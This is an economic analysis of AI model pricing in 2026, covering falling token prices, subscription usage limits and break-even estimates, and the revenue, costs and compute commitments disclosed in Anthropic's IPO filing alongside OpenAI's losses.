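Prices for most cheap models have fallen sharply. In early July, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 both cost $1 per million input tokens. By mid-November, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on shorter prompts. The labs don't publish what individual models cost to serve, so it isn't clear how close these prices are to cost. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in the Gemini 4 family, costs 15 times as much, though the older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $0.25 for input and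 $1.50 for output in August.

Some customers can get lower prices by sharing their data. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.2, a coding model, but only $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let Meta use their data to improve its products.

In the middle of the market, prices fell less evenly. OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 60 percent between June and September, and Anthropic cut Opus's by 20 percent, but Google plans a price increase for Gemini 4. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, and promised to publish the model's parameters within two weeks. A strong open-weight model is therefore not always 90 percent cheaper.

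Buyers who want the best available model pay more per token than they did at the start of 2026, though the new models are much more capable than the ones they replaced. OpenAI's main model was then GPT-5.4, which cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, even after the November cut. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25 in the spring, according to *deepseek is back*, a developer's review, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Anthropic's most expensive generally available model cost 10 times as much per token as its cheapest in June and 80 times as much in November.

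OpenAI and Anthropic have also tended to match each other's top prices rather than undercut them. GPT-6 Astra launched at the same $10 and $50 as Fable 5.1. A lab gains little from cutting its prices if it expects its rival to match the cut within a week.

Cheaper cache reads did lower costs for heavy users of coding agents at the top of the market. The coding session cost $28 with Fable 5 in June and costs $10.40 with Fable 5.2, less than the $14 it cost with the weaker Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's customers did less well. If GPT-5.4 had OpenAI's usual 90 percent discount on cache reads, the session cost about $7.25 with it at the start of the year, half of what it costs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

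Developers can keep charging these prices for top models only while customers see the models as clearly better than the alternatives. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and it scored 55 on a widely used index of AI ability, compared with 53 for each of them.

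## Are subscriptions sold below cost?

A customer on Claude's $200 plan pays $200 a month whether they ask one question or run coding agents day and night. Whether Anthropic makes money on the plan therefore depends on how many tokens the average subscriber uses and what those tokens cost to serve.

### Light users pay for heavy ones

Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Eight of them ask occasional questions and cost the company $5 each to serve. One costs $40, and another, who runs a coding agent, costs $100. The company takes in $200 and spends $180. If one of the light users starts running a coding agent too, at the same $100 cost, the company spends $275 and loses $75.

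Raising the price for everyone may not help, because light users are the most likely to leave and the remaining users cost more to serve on average. Companies limit use instead. Claude and ChatGPT show paying users a meter that runs from 0 to 100 percent, with one limit for each five-hour window and another for each week. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) explains that the monthly payment in effect buys a number of credits. Each model and type of token uses up credits at its own rate, which subscribers don't see.

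The weekly limit caps how much any one subscriber can cost the provider. The five-hour limit spreads use over the day, which helps when computers are full at noon and partly idle at night. OpenAI brought five-hour limits back for Plus subscribers in August 2026 to manage its computing resources, according to *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026).

Usage limits ration scarce computing power in place of a price, but they don't account for how much each user values extra use. A programmer with a deadline gets the same allowance as a hobbyist on the same plan, even if the programmer would pay $50 for another hour.

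### What SemiAnalysis measured

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic. It ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly limit, then calculated the tokens' cost at API list prices. TechSpot (2026) reports that a month of full use came to about $8,000 on the $200 Claude plan and $14,000 on the $200 ChatGPT plan. The usual guess had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

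Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a more detailed comparison in October. They sent each model repeated requests that used mostly one type of token, such as cache reads, and recorded how far the meter moved. By then the ranking had reversed, and Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times as much value as OpenAI's. OpenAI doubled the limits on its most expensive plans at the end of that month, so the gap has probably narrowed.

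They also warn against giving a plan a single dollar value. Credits don't follow API prices, so a plan's list-price value depends on the model and the kind of work. It also changes when list prices do. After the 54 percent fall in the cost of a coding session with Fable 5.1, an allowance worth $8,000 at the old prices would be worth about $3,700, even if it contained the same tokens and cost Anthropic the same to serve.

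### Why $8,000 of tokens doesn't cost $8,000

List prices include the seller's margin. If serving a token costs a fraction c of its list price, a subscriber who uses the whole $8,000 allowance costs Anthropic $8,000 × c. The plan breaks even when the average subscriber uses this share of the limit:

break-even use = 200 / (8,000 × c)

| Serving cost as a share of list price (c) | Cost of full use, Claude | Break-even use, Claude | Break-even use, ChatGPT |
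|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $1,200 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.25 | $2,000 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | $4,000 | 5% | 2.9% |
| 1 | $8,000 | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Anthropic loses money on a subscriber who always reaches the limit unless c is below 2.5 percent, a value that is hard to believe. But the plan can still make a profit overall if most subscribers use little of it.

SemiAnalysis put the break-even points at about 10 percent for the Claude plan and 5.7 percent for the ChatGPT plan. Both figures match c = 0.25, so the firm seems to have assumed that tokens cost both companies a quarter of their list price. The companies don't publish the real fraction.

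For the $20 and $100 plans, the break-even points were 20 percent at Anthropic and 11.4 percent at OpenAI. With the same c, full use of Anthropic's $100 plan is worth about $2,000 at list prices. The $200 plan therefore allows four times the use for twice the price, so the heaviest users get the largest discount.

The right value of c also depends on whether computing power is scarce. A subscriber's extra request costs little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but c is close to 1 if API customers are waiting to use them.

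### How much do subscribers use?

Neither company publishes average use, but an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025) gives some idea of it. Anthropic expected the weekly limits it introduced in 2025 to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers, and it mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. So most subscribers stayed below the limits, though the notice doesn't show how far below.

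Willison (2026), a fairly heavy user, checked his own records in May 2026 for *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. In 30 days he had used $1,199.79 of tokens at list prices on Anthropic's $100 plan and $980.37 on OpenAI's. At c = 0.25, serving him cost the two companies about $300 and $245, so both lost money on him. To break even, their serving costs would have had to be 8 to 10 percent of list price.

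Spending by companies that pay by the token is better evidence of ordinary use. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At c = 0.25, that much use costs Anthropic under $19, so a $20 plan would roughly cover the cost of serving someone with the same habits. A developer who spends the average $13 a day on Claude Code uses about $273 over 21 working days, which costs Anthropic about $68 to serve. Anthropic would make money on this developer on the $100 plan but lose money on the $20 plan. Private subscribers may behave differently, partly because no employer monitors their spending.

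Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also estimate that Anthropic's subscribers as a group bring in 10 percent of its revenue but can take up more than 40 percent of its inference compute, the computing power that runs models for users. If the share is 40 percent, other customers use 60 percent of the compute and provide 90 percent of the revenue, so subscribers pay about a sixth as much for the same amount of computing.

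Whether that sixth covers the cost depends on Anthropic's total serving bill. Subscriptions account for 40 percent of that bill and bring in 10 percent of revenue, so they break even if the bill is a quarter of revenue.

| Serving cost as a share of all revenue | Cost of serving subscribers per $1 they pay |
|---|---|
| 15% | $0.60 |
| 25% | $1.00 |
| 36% | $1.44 |
| 60% | $2.40 |

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put the share at 60 percent, which would mean subscriptions lost a lot of money. Costs have since fallen relative to revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If half of those expenses went to serving users and the rest to research and training, subscriptions about broke even. If three quarters went to serving users, Anthropic spent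 $1.44 on serving for every dollar subscribers paid.

Anthropic's subscriptions were therefore probably priced near or below the cost of serving them in 2026, and well below cost if we include a share of research and training. SemiAnalysis calls its numbers rough, and its phrase "can take up" suggests that 40 percent may be closer to a peak than an average. Subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but there is no comparable public estimate of the computing they use.

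### Why sell a plan that may lose money?

Megalaa and colleagues think subscriptions can make sense as marketing even when they lose money. They credit part of the recent growth of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the goodwill OpenAI earned by repeatedly resetting usage limits. This put pressure on Anthropic, which several times withdrew or softened cuts it had planned for its own subscriptions.

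Suppose a lab loses $200 a month on a developer like Willison for six months, a total of $1,200. If the developer's employer then signs a metered contract and the developer uses $273 of tokens a month, the lab keeps about $205 of that after serving costs and recovers the $1,200 in another six months. If only one developer in five brings in an employer, recovering the losses on all five takes almost two and a half years, and by then many of them may have moved to a rival.

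Another reason is to build habits. Someone who has paid for the month has no reason to ration their questions, so they try the tool on more tasks and learn where it helps. Tom's Guide expects this to build daily habits while the labs are still competing for users. But rivals can do the same, and someone who gets used to using AI won't necessarily keep using Claude.

Labs also learn from heavy use. In a 2025 notice, Anthropic called round-the-clock agents "remarkable" and said it wanted to support them, even as it limited them. Meta's large API discount for customers who share their data suggests that user data can be worth paying for. But no published figures show how much subscribers' feedback is worth to a lab.

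### Sorting users with a menu of plans

Even a seller with no rivals and no interest in growth might offer a choice of plans, because buyers' choices help it charge heavy users more. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, models how plans sort buyers in this way.

In this model, a single number, θ, captures each buyer's overall demand, even though people use AI for many different tasks. Suppose the value of using x million tokens on a task is w√x, where w is the task's importance. For buyers who divide their tokens to get the most total value, θ is the square root of the sum of the squared w's. A lawyer with one task of importance 10 has θ = 10, and so does a student with four tasks of importance 5, since √(4 × 25) = 10. The two get the same value from any allowance, so they choose the same plan, and the seller doesn't need to know what either uses AI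 for.

Suppose there are five light users with θ = 10 for every heavy user with θ = 20, and tokens cost $1 per million to serve. An allowance of x million tokens is worth 10√x dollars to a light user and 20√x dollars to a heavy one. If the seller could tell the two types apart, it would sell light users 25 million tokens for $50 and heavy users 100 million for $200, and keep all the surplus.

But the seller can't stop heavy users from choosing the smaller plan, which would give them $100 of value for $50. To keep them on the larger plan, the seller has to leave them at least the same $50 gain, so it can charge only $150. It earns more by making the smaller plan less attractive.

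| | Tokens | Price | Price per million | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light plan | 16 million | $40 | $2.50 | $24 |
| Heavy plan | 100 million | $160 | $1.60 | $60 |

If the seller shrinks the light plan from 25 to 16 million tokens, it makes $1 less profit on each light user. But a heavy user would then gain only $40 from the light plan, so the seller can charge $10 more for the heavy plan. Total profit from the six users rises from $175 to $180.

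This matches two features of real subscriptions: small plans have tighter limits than costs alone would require, and heavy users pay less per token. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a leading lab whose rivals sell a weaker model at cost, as hosts of open-weight models nearly do. Buyers with little need for AI choose the cheap model, and those with the greatest need get the same plan from the leader as they would without these rivals. For buyers in between, the leader has to offer a deal just good enough to keep them from choosing the cheap model. According to TSE, this means lower prices for mid-range users in practice.

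But the theory can't explain why a seller would accept a loss. In the example, both plans bring in more than they cost to serve, even though buyers use every token. A $200 plan that would cost $2,000 to serve if fully used makes sense only if the seller expects most of the allowance to go unused or is accepting losses to grow.

### From flat rates to meters

Coding agents have made the flat rate harder to sustain, because a script can use tokens all night unattended. The clearest response came from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which moved every plan to metered billing on 1 June 2026. Subscribers get monthly credits, which they spend at each model's API list price, and those on paid plans can buy more (GitHub, 2026). Growth in use had already led Microsoft to stop accepting new sign-ups for some individual plans, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026).

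Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average Copilot user under the flat rate, and as much as $80 on some (许, 2026, *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*). A $19 plan now includes $19 of credits. Users on Reddit estimated that a single session with a coding agent could cost $30 to $40, enough to use up the month's credits.

GitHub had more reason than the labs to make this change. It buys some of its models from Anthropic and presumably pays close to the list price for them. With c near 1, even modest use makes a flat plan unprofitable.

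The labs have also moved their large business customers to usage-based billing. Anthropic used to charge companies a flat $40 or $200 per user, which worked only while most employees used a small part of their allowance, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. Anthropic now charges a smaller fee per seat and bills tokens separately. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026, and Willison found that large companies now pay both labs the full API price. Individuals and small teams still get deep discounts.

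For those customers, the labs mostly adjust limits rather than prices. In May 2026 Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It later extended the offer, then announced a permanent increase of 25 percent over the original limits, starting on 14 September. This cut the promotional limits by 17 percent, which raised the price per token by 20 percent for anyone who always reached the limit. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice several times before realizing it was bad news.

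On 29 September OpenAI announced a larger cut, which would halve use on its $200 plan from 30 October, and introduced a $500 plan, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026). Subscribers objected, and on 30 October OpenAI instead doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, according to *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was removing the five-hour limit from its own $200 plan for verified accounts but leaving the weekly limit unchanged.

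Subscribers have trouble telling how much usage they are getting. In November OpenAI emailed Codex users to say that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests, so they would reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta (2026) points out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. A proposed class action, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), alleges that Anthropic's marketing of its Max plans was misleading.

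From December, OpenAI is combining the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex and measuring them in tokens rather than messages. Quick chat replies don't count toward the total, according to *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thus keeps a flat rate for the use that costs it least to serve and meters the use that can make a flat rate unprofitable.

### Cheap plans, free users and advertising

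The cheapest subscriptions, which people use mostly for chat, have fallen in price. In June 2026 Google cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, after cutting its top plan from $250 to $200, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Meta, which had always offered its AI for free, began testing plans at $7.99 to $19.99.

In February 2026, only 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were paying consumer subscribers. OpenAI began showing ads that month. Free users could avoid the ads by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer messages a day. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August.

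Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is about 10 cents a month for each of 850 million free users. A short question with 1,000 tokens of input and 400 of output costs 0.03 cents at GPT-6 Luna's list prices and 2.4 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's. So 10 cents buys about 330 questions with the small model but only four with the frontier model. Advertising on this scale could pay for a useful free chatbot, but not for free access to the frontier model.

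Ji and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how advertising changes the rest of a company's menu of plans. A single company chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. Better answers cost more to produce but make the ads beside them more valuable. However, ads make the service less useful, for example because people trust a product recommendation less when someone may have paid for it.

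Advertising can fund service for people who would otherwise get nothing useful, so some users of the free plan gain. But it can also raise the price for subscribers who never see an ad. Suppose someone values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and would gain $8 from a cheaper plan. The company can charge them at most $22 before they prefer the cheaper plan. If ads make that plan worse and reduce the gain to $5, the company can charge $25 for the same ad-free service.

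In some versions of the model, consumers as a whole do best under a moderate legal limit on advertising, because a complete ban removes the money that pays for better free service and unlimited ads spoil too much of that service. When computing gets cheaper, the company improves quality and shows fewer ads to some users. Its advertising revenue can still grow because the remaining ads appear beside better answers.

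Ji and colleagues derive these results from assumptions rather than from data on ChatGPT. Competition would weaken the result about subscribers, because the company in their model has no rivals and a premium customer can only move to one of its cheaper plans. A ChatGPT subscriber asked to pay $25 can switch to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has never sold advertising.

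## What do low prices do to the labs' revenue and profits?

A lab can afford to lose money on some subscribers if its other customers pay enough. Outsiders could only estimate whether they did until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public. Newspapers have since obtained OpenAI's latest results.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion. By the end of September 2026, it had taken in another $33.2 billion.

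| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.10 | $1.70 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter revenue comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and the later revenue comes from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The second-quarter computing cost comes from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The other two computing costs follow from growth rates in Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The operating result is revenue minus operating costs, including research.

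Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77 percent in the third quarter, while its revenue rose by 47 percent. It spent $5 billion that quarter on computing under short-term contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such contracts cost much more than multi-year ones. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable gifts with shares. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about 8 percent of revenue, the same as in the second quarter.

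Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it came from an accounting rule, as AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains. Some investors had lent Anthropic money in return for a right to shares. The shares it owed them rose in value as the company did, and the rule counts that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid out nothing.

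Anthropic has plenty of cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $0.5 billion on equipment and other long-term assets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should go to the company, because it offered 97 percent of the shares itself and existing investors offered the rest, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

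### What does the 85 percent margin measure?

After the filing, Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew attention to an 85 percent margin, a much better figure than the operating result. It matches Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue, mainly the cost of serving customers, of $2.4 billion. That leaves $13.9 billion, or 85 percent of revenue.

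The margin excludes the cost of developing models. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for research at $9.7 billion in the same six months. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where computing costs for the half-year total only $9.0 billion, including serving. Perhaps the $9.7 billion also covers other research costs, such as staff. In any case, for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving, 60 cents on research and 30 cents on everything else, so it lost about 4 cents.

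The margin has risen quickly. Kahn reports that revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while the cost of revenue grew by 135 percent. So a year earlier, serving customers cost about $1.0 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a margin of 12 percent. Epoch AI estimated a margin of 40 percent for all of 2025.

A serving cost of 15 percent of revenue also suggests that subscriptions bring in more than they cost to serve. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of the half-year's revenue came from companies that pay for what they use, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. If subscribers use 40 percent of the computing that serves customers, as SemiAnalysis estimates, Anthropic spent about 30 cents serving them for each dollar they paid. SemiAnalysis puts subscriptions at 10 percent of revenue, which would raise the cost to about 60 cents.

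The true margin may be lower than 85 percent, because companies have some choice about where they record costs. Some count the cost of serving free users as marketing. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a cut of each sale. If the cut were 20 percent and Anthropic recorded it outside the cost of revenue, the margin after subtracting it would be about 77 percent.

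### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but reporters have seen its audited results for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing.

The next table compares the two labs' results for 2026. The results are "adjusted" to leave out pay in shares and, for Anthropic, charity charges.

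| | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Share-based pay cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that included, OpenAI lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025.

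Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why the press reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as both $70 billion and $50 billion. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

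If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, which would close more than half of the gap between the two companies. OpenAI's loss wouldn't change, because the cloud companies' cut would also appear as a cost.

### What if a lab raised its prices by 20 percent?

Suppose a lab with revenue of $100 million and serving costs of $50 million raises all its prices by 20 percent. If its price elasticity is 1.11, the estimate for hosts of open-weight models, the quantity it sells falls to 1.2^−1.11, or 82 percent, of its old level. Revenue falls to 1.2 × 82, or about $98 million, and serving costs fall to $41 million. Revenue minus serving costs therefore rises 14 percent, from $50 million to $57 million, even though revenue falls.

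The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and for a lab whose serving costs are 15 percent of revenue, as Anthropic's were in the first half of 2026. Profit here means revenue minus serving costs.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Profit, serving costs at 50% | Profit, serving costs at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | +10% | +28% | +13% |
| 1.11 | −18% | −2% | +14% | +1% |
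| 1.88 | −29% | −15% | −1% | −12% |

The last column matters most for Anthropic. When tokens cost little to serve, a lab saves little by selling fewer of them, so a price rise increases profit only if sales fall little. In the first half of 2026, raising prices by 20 percent would have increased Anthropic's profit by about $1.8 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about $0.1 billion at 1.11. At 1.88, its profit would have fallen by $1.7 billion.

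OpenAI could not plausibly have raised prices enough to cover its adjusted costs in the third quarter. It would have needed to charge 2.1 times its actual prices, even if every customer had stayed and used just as much.

These calculations leave out what rivals would do. If they matched the increase, customers would have less reason to switch, and the lab's elasticity would be closer to the top row. If they kept their prices and advertised the difference, it would be closer to the bottom row or beyond it.

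They also leave out later years. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A lab might have 100 customers who each spend $100 this year and would spend $900 next year, with serving costs at half of revenue at normal prices. If the lab raises its prices by 20 percent for one year and five customers leave for good, its profit is $1,650 higher this year and $2,250 lower next year than it would have been without the increase. The increase therefore reduces its total profit over the two years by $600.

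The effect of a price rise on profit also depends on the lab's capacity. If a lab has more customers than it can serve, others replace those who leave, so it sells as many tokens as before at the higher price and its profit rises by 40 percent, from $50 million to $70 million. But if the lab has already paid for its computers and has some to spare, it saves almost nothing when customers leave. At an elasticity of 1.11, the price rise would then reduce profit by 4 percent instead of raising it by 14 percent.

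### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. The price war began in the third quarter, but the direct effect of Anthropic's own price cuts was small. The company says that contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown by 52 percent, so price cuts explain about 5 percentage points of a slowdown of almost 100.

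The $600 million is slightly more than the quarter's operating loss, so Anthropic would have roughly broken even if customers had used just as much at the old prices. Some presumably used more because prices were lower. However, the quarter included only part of the price war. Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cache reads on 1 September and the price of Opus on 22 September, so the full effect won't show until the fourth quarter.

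Rivals' price cuts may have done more damage by drawing customers away. OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent as Anthropic's slowed. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, while OpenAI added about $1.0 billion and then $3.3 billion. Together they added slightly more in the third quarter than in the second, which suggests that demand for AI was still growing but a larger share of the new spending went to OpenAI.

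Low prices may not be the reason. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems over how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra can explain only part of this, because it came out on 3 September, less than a month before the quarter ended.

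The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and a greater focus on agents. OpenAI introduced all three within a few weeks, so quarterly totals don't show how much each contributed. Both price and quality probably contributed to Anthropic's slowdown. Part of the slowdown would have happened anyway, since a company that kept growing by 144 percent a quarter would be 35 times as large after a year.

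### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and data centers over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments that are not in that total. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount, even if it has no use for the computers.

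Its customers have promised much less. In June, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion in services not yet delivered. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra reports that the five largest customers provided 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion.

About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, so at that rate these payments alone would use up all of its revenue. For computing costs to stay at their third-quarter share of revenue, about 58 percent, Anthropic would need roughly $120 billion in sales over the year. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic can pay a bill in one year and record the cost in another.

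Labs commit to computing costs before they know how much they will earn, which Strauss and O'Reilly call "the airline problem". An airline pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full, and Anthropic typically reserves computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Suppose a lab reserves $50 million of computing because it expects to sell $100 million of tokens. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 30 percent and it sells the same number of tokens, revenue falls to $70 million and profit falls from $50 million to $20 million. If a quarter of its customers also leave, revenue falls to $52.5 million and profit to $2.5 million.

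That lab now has idle computers, so it gains by selling the spare capacity at almost any price, as airlines do with empty seats. If several labs reserve too much computing for the same year, the price war could become much worse. For now labs have too little computing, which is why Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter.

Anthropic has some protection, since its cash and credit could cover the next twelve months' commitments about three times over. Some contracts are also flexible, such as one with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic also accepts less revenue per token in return for more predictable sales, by offering large customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

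### Expected prices and the size of the next model

A lab has to decide how much to spend on a model before it knows what price the model will fetch. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, study this decision for a single lab without rivals. They assume that the price of a token is

price = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here q is the model's quality and t is the number of tokens sold. The function f rises with quality because a better model can do more of the tasks that buyers need. ω sets how much buyers pay for quality, and δ sets how quickly the price has to fall to sell more tokens. A better model needs both more parameters and more training data, so it costs more to train and to run.

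A small example shows why expected prices matter. Suppose buyers will pay v dollars for the first token and a dollar less for each one after that, and ignore serving costs. The lab earns the most by selling v/2 tokens at v/2 dollars each, which brings in v²/4 dollars before training costs. It can build a small model with v = 20 for $30, or a large one with v = 24 for $60.

| | Small model | Large model |
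|---|---|---|
| Sales at the expected prices | $100 | $144 |
| Profit after training | $70 | $84 |
| Sales if buyers pay 25 percent less | $56 | $81 |
| Profit after training | $26 | $21 |

At the higher prices, the large model brings in $44 more than the small one and costs $30 more to train. When buyers pay 25 percent less for both, the large model brings in only $25 more, so the lab should build the small one.

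The same thing happens in Hao and Merrill's model. If serving costs are small and f is the logarithm of quality, the most profitable training budget is roughly proportional to the square of ω. A lab that expects buyers to pay half as much for quality should then spend only about a quarter as much on training.

Hao and Merrill also calculate upper limits on how fast a profit-maximizing lab would increase its training budget, given improvements in chips and methods. The limit is 4.1-fold a year if the price rises with the logarithm of quality, and 7.6-fold if it rises in direct proportion to quality. The computing used for training grows about 5-fold a year, so they conclude that labs are already spending too much unless each improvement in quality is worth almost as much to buyers as the one before.

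But the comparison seems to mix units, because the limits apply to dollars and the 5-fold growth to computing. Hao and Merrill assume that each dollar buys 37 percent more computing every year, so 5-fold growth in computing requires about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is below both limits. Being below them doesn't show that the spending is profitable, since the best budget could be well below an upper limit. Their conclusion is better supported if chips stop improving, because labs would then have to increase spending 5-fold to get the same growth in computing, which is more than either limit would allow.

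The model also holds the number of buyers fixed, but Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. A growing market can justify a larger training budget even as prices fall, because the lab spreads the cost over many more tokens. Competition could raise or lower the budget, since lower prices reduce the return on improving quality, but a lab that falls behind may lose most of its customers.

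### What Anthropic's filing leaves out

Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it sells, or its revenue and costs per token. So when revenue rises by 47 percent, investors can't tell whether Anthropic sold 47 percent more tokens at the same average price or twice as many at a price 27 percent lower. The first would suggest that customers will pay current prices, and the second that growth depends on cutting them. Oil and gas companies have to publish their production, average selling price and average production cost. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI labs to publish equivalent figures, using a common definition of a token.

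Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of its reserved computing capacity it already uses. Without that number, investors can't judge whether the company is short of capacity or about to have too much.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually for computing, or how much it earns through each company's sales of its models. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic too. As of early November, Anthropic had not filed its computing contracts with the three companies. Strauss and O'Reilly, writing at that time, think existing rules already require it to file contracts on which its business substantially depends, but that reporting on tokens would need new industry standards.

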